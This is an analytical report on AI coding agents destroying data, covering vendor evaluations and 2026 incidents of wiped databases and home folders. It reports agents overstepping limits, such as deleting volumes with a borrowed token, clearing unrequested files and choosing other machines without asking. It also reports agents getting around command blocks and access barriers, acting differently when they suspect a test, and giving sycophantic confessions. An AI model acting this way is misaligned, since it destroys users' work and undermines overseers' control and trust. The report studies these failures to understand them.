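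The second test starts from real coding sessions inside Anthropic in which a model had deleted files, killed running jobs or forced changes through without permission. The researchers cut each session off just before the destructive action and had Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each choose the next action. Mythos Preview was less destructive, though how much less depended heavily on which model had produced the original session.

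Both models acted destructively in fewer than half of these attempts, even though the situations had already led to a destructive action once. Missing information may contribute to such accidents, but it can't fully explain why only some attempts go wrong, because the model has the same record each time.

The improvement did not continue steadily in later models. In its overall assessment of behaviour, Anthropic rates Claude Mythos 5 as roughly level with Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview, and notes that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions. With Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from very low to low. It did so because of a series of incidents in cybersecurity tests, so the change is weak evidence about accidental deletions.

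The Mythos Preview card also directly supports the critics' argument about exposure. Anthropic found that the model made reckless use of its tools less often than earlier models did, but the company had seen more incidents with it. Anthropic attributes the increase mainly to the model's wider use, and to a lesser extent to worse behaviour in early versions.

### Better perception or more caution

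An agent can avoid destroying data because it knows what the data is, or because it leaves alone anything it isn't sure about. Knowledge and caution both raise its score on these tests, and the result may be the same for users, but only better knowledge means that the agent makes fewer mistakes about its environment.

OpenAI's training for the overwrite test mainly encourages caution. During training, a simulated user made edits that conflicted with the agent's work, and the agent was rewarded for not reversing them. A model could learn from this to leave unfamiliar changes alone without getting better at working out where they came from. It would still have to notice the changes, which may be one reason larger models did better.

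In some failures on the test, the agent knows about the work it deletes or reverses. When OpenAI studied whether monitors could detect destructive behaviour from a model's written reasoning, it found that Sol described its plans to delete or reverse existing work more explicitly than GPT-5.5 did. An agent with such a plan may still be wrong about whose work it is, or whether anyone needs it.

The effect of the confirmation policy supports the same conclusion. Sol's rate of destructive actions in office work fell from 2.9% to 0.0% when it received instructions about when to ask for approval. The instructions contained no facts about the files or accounts involved. The policy can prevent some mistakes even when the agent's perception is no better, because a user who is asked for approval may notice that the agent has the wrong file or account.

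Astra also improved on tests that depend much more on restraint than on perception. In one, an automated reviewer blocks the agent's command and tells it not to try anything similar. OpenAI found that Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of cases at maximum effort, and Astra never did. In another, the agent meets a barrier such as an "access denied" message, and Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of cases and Astra in 19%. The agent can see the obstacle in both tests, so most of this progress must come from respecting it. The same change could explain Astra's better result on data loss, though better recognition of the right target may have helped.

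### Destructive actions the model represents as wrong

Anthropic has more direct evidence that some destructive actions do not result from factual errors. Its researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that tend to occur with a particular concept. In early versions of Mythos Preview, they found that features associated with unsafe or forbidden behaviour were often active while the model did something destructive or overstepped its permissions. Anthropic similarly concluded that Mythos 5's internal activity indicated the model was aware that such actions were violations.

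An agent that believes a live database is a test copy has no reason to treat emptying it as forbidden. If a model does represent the action as forbidden, better knowledge of the environment would probably not have been enough to stop it.

In one training task, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool. It emptied the files instead, and a feature associated with guilt over wrongdoing became active as it considered doing so. The user wanted the files gone, so this was not an accident, but it shows that a model can accurately represent what it is doing to a file and represent that action as a violation.

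In a less clear case, an early version of Mythos Preview needed a credential to complete a task and tried to extract one from the memory of a running program. Features related to security risks and unsafe code were active at the time. According to Anthropic, this suggests that the model recognised the danger, but does not clearly show that it considered the action wrong. Anthropic's method for turning the model's internal activity into readable descriptions can also invent details.

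An agent may know that overwriting a colleague's branch of a project is dangerous and also wrongly believe that the colleague has finished with it. The features show that the model was aware of the risk, but it may still have had some facts wrong. Anthropic's findings therefore establish that ignorance alone doesn't explain some destructive actions, but they don't show what share of accidents this applies to.

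Other experiments changed how carefully the model behaved without giving it new information. The researchers cut off coding sessions before a destructive action, as in the second test, and artificially strengthened certain patterns inside an early version of Mythos Preview. When they strengthened patterns linked to caution or perfectionism, the model deliberated more and destroyed less. Strengthening patterns linked to feeling peaceful or relaxed had the opposite effect. Caution clearly matters, but the extra deliberation may also have helped the model draw better conclusions from what it had already seen.

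Anthropic also measured how this behaviour changed with the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The researchers took sessions in which the finished model had misbehaved and compared how the raw and finished models would continue them. The finished model was only modestly less destructive and was more prone to overstepping its task. The comparison probably understates the benefit of the training, because it leaves out every session in which the training had prevented the damage.

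The existing scores combine perception and caution. OpenAI and Anthropic could separate the two by recording what an agent looked at before each destructive action and what it took the target to be. If newer models destroyed less data because they identified the target correctly more often, that would support the optimists' view of perception. If they identified it no better but stopped more often, the improvement would come from caution. The direct training, the effect of the confirmation policy and the evidence from inside the models all suggest that caution accounts for a large part of the trend.

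### How the tests compare with real runs

Most of these tests focus on a single risky moment. Anthropic's test on real sessions samples one action, and OpenAI's simulation covers only the agent's response to the last request. The record the agent receives may already contain a false belief from earlier, but the test does not measure how often long runs produce one. OpenAI's test of undoing work does involve long runs, and agents score much lower on it than on the overwrite test.

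The tests also plant conflicts much more often than they arise in ordinary work, so Sol's 17% failure rate on them does not mean that it overwrites something in 17% of real runs. But a long run may contain several such conflicts. If Sol handled each one correctly 83% of the time, independently of the others, it would get through four without damage only 47% of the time.

Longer runs or more tasks could also cancel the gains. Failures on the overwrite test fell about 3.4-fold between GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.5, which came out a little over seven months apart. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows about 3.5-fold in that time. Users who lengthened their runs at the same rate, and met proportionally more conflicts, would have seen little or no reduction in overwritten work per run. Similarly, Astra has a lower rate of serious flags than Sol, but the total number would be the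 same if people gave Astra slightly more than twice as many tasks.

OpenAI advises people to supervise GPT-5.6's coding work, particularly on long runs. The model has already deleted real data, which OpenAI called an "honest mistake", according to The Decoder.

### Awareness of being tested

A model may be more careful in a suspected test than in real use. In OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. This difference does not seem to explain Astra's advantage, because Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol when OpenAI counted only the tasks on which neither model mentioned a test.

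That check can't detect suspicions that a model never writes down. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found that the model mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at maximum reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. In a broad audit of its behaviour, Anthropic's Mythos Preview commented about 30% more often than Opus 4.6 that it was being tested. Anthropic attributes the increase mainly to more frequent refusals and different wording.

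A model can also be less careful when it suspects a test. If it thinks nothing in its environment is real, it may see no harm in deleting things, and its score will then exaggerate the danger. On a real system, the same suspicion is a mistake about the state of the environment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Astra, notes that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside the limits of their task.

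## Accidents with recent models: what the agent believed and what was true

In 2026, agents running some of the strongest public models wiped at least three live databases and deleted files from several people's home folders. Most of these agents seem to have been wrong about a fact they could have checked with one more command. The evidence comes mainly from the victims and the companies involved, so readers have to infer what the agents believed from what they did.

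### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The fullest account is founder Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a test version of the software, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for the access token it needed and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one delete request, and Railway's system deleted the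 volume, which held the live data, without asking for confirmation.

Crane restored a three-month-old backup, which left his customers with no record of the people arriving to collect cars. He spent the next day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the full database, according to Abdelwahab's post on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

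### Deleted home folders

On 10 July, the day after OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, the investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files on his Mac to an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026) attributes the loss to a sub-agent that the main agent had launched to review its work. The sub-agent misread `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, and then ran `rm -rf` on the home folder itself. That command deletes a folder and everything in it without using the bin. Shumer stopped it before it finished.

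Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex coding agent team, explained the pattern in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. OpenAI had investigated "a handful" of reports. In most of them, the agent had full access to the computer, with no sandbox (a barrier that confines it to certain folders) and no automatic review of its commands. The agent tried to set `$HOME` to a temporary folder and then deleted the real home folder, which Sottiaux called an "honest mistake".

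Many programs write settings and other files to the home folder, so an agent can keep a test separate by pointing `$HOME` to another folder, then delete `$HOME` afterwards. This is safe only while the variable keeps its new value. If the agent changes `$HOME` in one command-line session and cleans up in another, for example, it deletes the user's own files.

Sottiaux promised a post-mortem. In its follow-up, OpenAI gave the same cause, according to a summary in Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*. OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system variables in this way, strengthened the automatic checks on risky deletions, and added safety training against destructive behaviour.

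Ticong (2026) reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* that a third developer, Joey Kudish, had a similar accident. Sol finished his task correctly, then began a clean-up he had not requested. It gave a sub-agent a wrong or incomplete path, and the sub-agent started deleting files from his home folder. Kudish had backups and recovered.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 made a similar mistake when it wiped a home folder because of a clash between variables, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

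### Two live databases treated as disposable

On 13 July, GPT-5.6 Sol emptied the live database of a side project belonging to Bruno Lemos, a software engineer. Lemos had asked for sample data for local testing. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672* (2026) reports that the agent ran the project's test suite and then a clean-up that emptied the users table and every table that depended on it. The address given for the test database in the project's settings led to the live one.

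The settings were apparently wrong before the agent started, and anyone running the same tests would probably have emptied the same database. The case closely resembles Rapoport's experiment with the misdirected clean-up script.

Later that month, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the database of a personal website, a case retold in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026). The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and let it run commands and fix problems by itself. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing database structure, to compare two versions of the site's structure. For this comparison, Prisma can use a "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds from the project's stored change history. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the address of the shadow database.

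Prisma reset all 22 tables, deleting users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. It did not recreate two of the tables because the stored history was out of date. Within minutes the agent noticed that something was wrong, said it had to stop and check for damage, told the developer that the database was gone, and took the blame. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other copies.

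Antipov writes that the agent mistook the live database for a temporary one, but the commands it ran are also consistent with a different mistake. The agent may have known that the address was live but not that Prisma empties any database it is given as a shadow. The command's name, `migrate diff`, suggests a harmless comparison. In that case the agent was wrong about the tool, and checking the address would not have helped.

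### Links mistaken for folders

In September, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post is no longer available, but TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* includes part of it. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* summarises the cause.

The agent was repairing software that analyses historical stock option prices. It completed most of the work, but while rebuilding a test environment it deleted live files. The environment contained junctions, which are Windows links that look and behave like ordinary folders but lead to files stored elsewhere. The agent treated the junctions as real folders and followed them into the live files. The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository, the record of earlier versions, beyond recovery.

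### False beliefs, guesses and ignored rules

The table shows the most likely reading of each accident.

| Accident | What the agent seems to have believed | What was true | A check that would have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, Claude Opus 4.6 | The deletion would affect only the test environment | The volume held live data | Look up which environments use the volume |
| Shumer, GPT-5.6 Sol | The folder was temporary | It was the home folder | List the folder before deleting it |
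| Lemos, GPT-5.6 Sol | The tests would use a test database | The test address led to the live database | Compare the test address with the live one |
| Personal website, Claude Opus 5 | The database was disposable, or the command would not change it | The database was live, and the command emptied it | Compare the addresses, or read Prisma's documentation |
| Project files, Claude Code | The folders belonged to the test environment | They were links to live files | List the folders in a way that shows links |

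In the Shumer, Lemos and junction cases, the agent probably had some evidence for its false belief. It had tried to redirect `$HOME`, the settings labeled the database as a test database, and the junctions looked like folders. More intelligence might help here, but only if it made the agent suspicious of evidence that looked fine.

The PocketOS accident looks more like the result of an unchecked guess. Nothing in Crane's account suggests the agent had any evidence that the volume belonged only to the test environment. The Opus 5 accident probably also came from a guess, about either the database or the tool.

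The evidence that the PocketOS agent ignored its rules is less clear than the headlines suggest, although the incident is the usual example of this behavior. The rule the agent later quoted forbids destructive Git commands unless the user asks for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a Git command, so the agent broke the spirit of the rule but perhaps not its wording. OpenAI's warning about Sol describes the same habit. Ticong reports that the company found the model could assume an action was allowed unless someone had explicitly forbidden it.

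Better knowledge of its environment would probably have kept the agent from deleting the PocketOS data, because an agent trying to repair a test environment has no reason to destroy live bookings. It would not have stopped the agent from borrowing a token and deleting something without asking. Kudish's unrequested clean-up was also partly a case of an agent acting without permission.

The clearest case of a crossed boundary comes from OpenAI's own testing. A user approved the removal of three named virtual machines (computers simulated in the cloud). Sol could not find them, chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted workspaces that may have contained unsaved work. Sol had detected that its search failed, but it may have wrongly guessed that the user meant the other machines. The safe response to that uncertainty was to ask. According to The Decoder,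 OpenAI found that instructions to be especially persistent make such behaviour worse.

### Why a confession is weak evidence

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted PocketOS's production database. The agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, had not read Railway's documentation, and had violated every principle it had been given. Crane presents this as an admission on the record. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises caution because some of the details come from the chatbot itself.

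The agent wrote its explanation when it already knew that the data was gone and that the user was upset. A language model can then produce a plausible account by reading its record and working out what must have gone wrong, as an outsider would. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* adds that agents can be sycophantic, which would push them towards accepting blame. The confession opens by quoting what seems to be an instruction never to guess, then describes the accident as a breach of it. With different instructions, the agent might have described the same events differently.

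Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the agent guessed and that it misread some output. If the agent would write "I guessed" 90% of the time after guessing and 80% of the time after misreading, the confession raises the probability that it guessed only from 50% to 53%.

Parts of a confession can still be useful. Crane could check the log to see whether the agent had really never looked up the volume, but no log of commands can confirm the agent's claim that it believed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Reasoning that the agent wrote before it acted, or a list of what it had looked at by then, would be better evidence of that belief, though still imperfect.

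For some accidents, the agent's own account is nearly the only evidence of what happened. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reports that an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro wiped a database while troubleshooting an administrator's login. The agent said it had tried to reset a password and had accidentally deleted all the tables. Resetting a password does not normally delete tables, so the explanation leaves out the step that deleted them.

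The developers also have a stake in their explanations. OpenAI looks better if the error was an "honest mistake" than if it was "reckless", and Crane looks better if Cursor and Railway are to blame. But Sottiaux at least describes a specific mechanism, and it fits the command that wiped Shumer's files.

### How permissions and backups multiplied the damage

At PocketOS, one wrong belief led to a serious loss only because several safeguards were missing. The token worked across the whole Railway account. Crane complains that Railway's tokens cannot be limited to one environment or one kind of operation. Abdelwahab replies that Railway does offer tokens limited to a single project and environment, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work needed.

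A token limited to the test environment would have made the agent's belief true. Even if the agent had made the same guess and sent the same request, it could not have affected the live data. Limiting the token takes less work than building a better model, and it doesn't depend on the agent noticing anything.

Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but requests sent directly by a program took effect immediately, and the agent sent its request that way. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to direct requests.

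Railway also kept the customer's backups on the same volume as the data, so deleting the volume appeared to destroy both. Crane's data survived because Railway kept copies elsewhere in case of fires and hardware failures. For more than a day, he did not know whether those copies could help him.

The September accident had the same weakness. A Git repository usually sits inside the project folder, so it protects against a bad edit but not against the loss of the folder. The developer had no remote copy, so the deletion also destroyed the project's history. With a remote copy, restoring the files should have taken an hour or two. Kudish lost files through much the same kind of error as Shumer, but Kudish had backups, so the loss was only an annoyance.

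In the damage formula, separate backups and delayed deletion reduce the share of errors that affect an irreversible action, even if the agent makes as many errors as before. These safeguards are especially important because people can rarely intervene in time. The September agent deleted about 470 files a second, and the PocketOS deletion finished before anyone could have read the command.

Permissions are a harder trade-off. Full access is convenient because the agent doesn't have to stop. OpenAI does not regard full access as an excuse, though. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, Sottiaux says the system should not behave this way even without safeguards.

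### What the accidents show about the trend

These accidents show that leading models still make some elementary mistakes about the systems they work in. Crane stresses that the model was Anthropic's flagship, not a cheaper one. Reports have continued with newer models. In lasertiger's *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a user says that GPT-6 Sol wrecked the software that runs a Linux server's services, which cost more than $10,000. It is unclear what caused the accident.

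The accidents give only limited support to the critics' argument about long runs. Shumer's loss came an hour and 21 minutes into a session with several agents, according to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog. But the PocketOS agent was on a routine task, and Opus 5 destroyed its database within ten minutes, so a dangerous belief can arise early. Handing work to sub-agents may be a more specific risk than the length of a run, since both Shumer's and Kudish's accidents involved a sub-agent with a wrong path.

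The GPT-5.6 deletions also show that errors in different people's runs are not independent. Everyone who uses a new model gets the same habits, so one bad habit can cause accidents for several people within days, and a single fix can then reach all of them. A cluster of accidents after a release may therefore reflect one habit more than the model's general reliability. Sol was somewhat less careful than GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's overwrite test, but earlier agents also deleted too much. A user in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* describes losing 700 GB after asking an agent running GPT-5.4 to delete unnecessary files from one project.

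Counting the reports cannot show whether accidents are becoming more or less likely. The number of public reports is roughly

reports = runs × accidents per run × share of accidents that become public

The number of reported accidents doesn't show whether the accident rate is rising or falling, because developers do not publish the number of runs and nobody knows what share of accidents people report. Suppose reports double in a year and the share of accidents reported stays the same. If the number of runs grew tenfold, the accident rate fell to a fifth of its earlier level, but if runs grew by only half, the rate rose by a third.

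That share probably varies a lot. Shumer is well known and his post had 4.5 million views, but someone who restores a lost folder from a backup may never mention it. Early reports can also exaggerate the damage, as Crane's did through no fault of his own, and a deleted post like the one from September is hard to check. Сизов (2026), in *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли*, notes that a few users' complaints are not statistical proof that the model is to blame, because many other things could have gone wrong. It can also be unclear which model was running. Before the 700 GB home folder was deleted, Anthropic's safety system had automatically switched the user to Opus 4.8.

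Public databases have rules for what they count, but they don't show how often these accidents happen. Ticong describes three developers who lost data to Sol in July. The AI Incident Database has one entry for Shumer and another for Lemos, while the OECD's incident monitor has a single entry for the whole group, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). The AI Incident Database requires a report from outside the database for each new incident. It groups later cases with the same cause, harm and system under the first one, so a hundred identical deletions could count as one. This is sensible for a catalogue of the ways AI systems fail, but it makes the total useless as a measure of frequency.

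OpenAI's statement that these deletions happen "extremely rarely" also lacks a known denominator. If five happened in ten million runs, the rate would be one in two million. But Sottiaux links most of them to full access without a sandbox or automatic review. If only 1% of runs had those settings and all five deletions came from them, the rate in those runs would be one in 20,000. OpenAI's comparison of Sol and Astra on its internal coding tasks has a known denominator, but it was a simulation, so no files were at risk.
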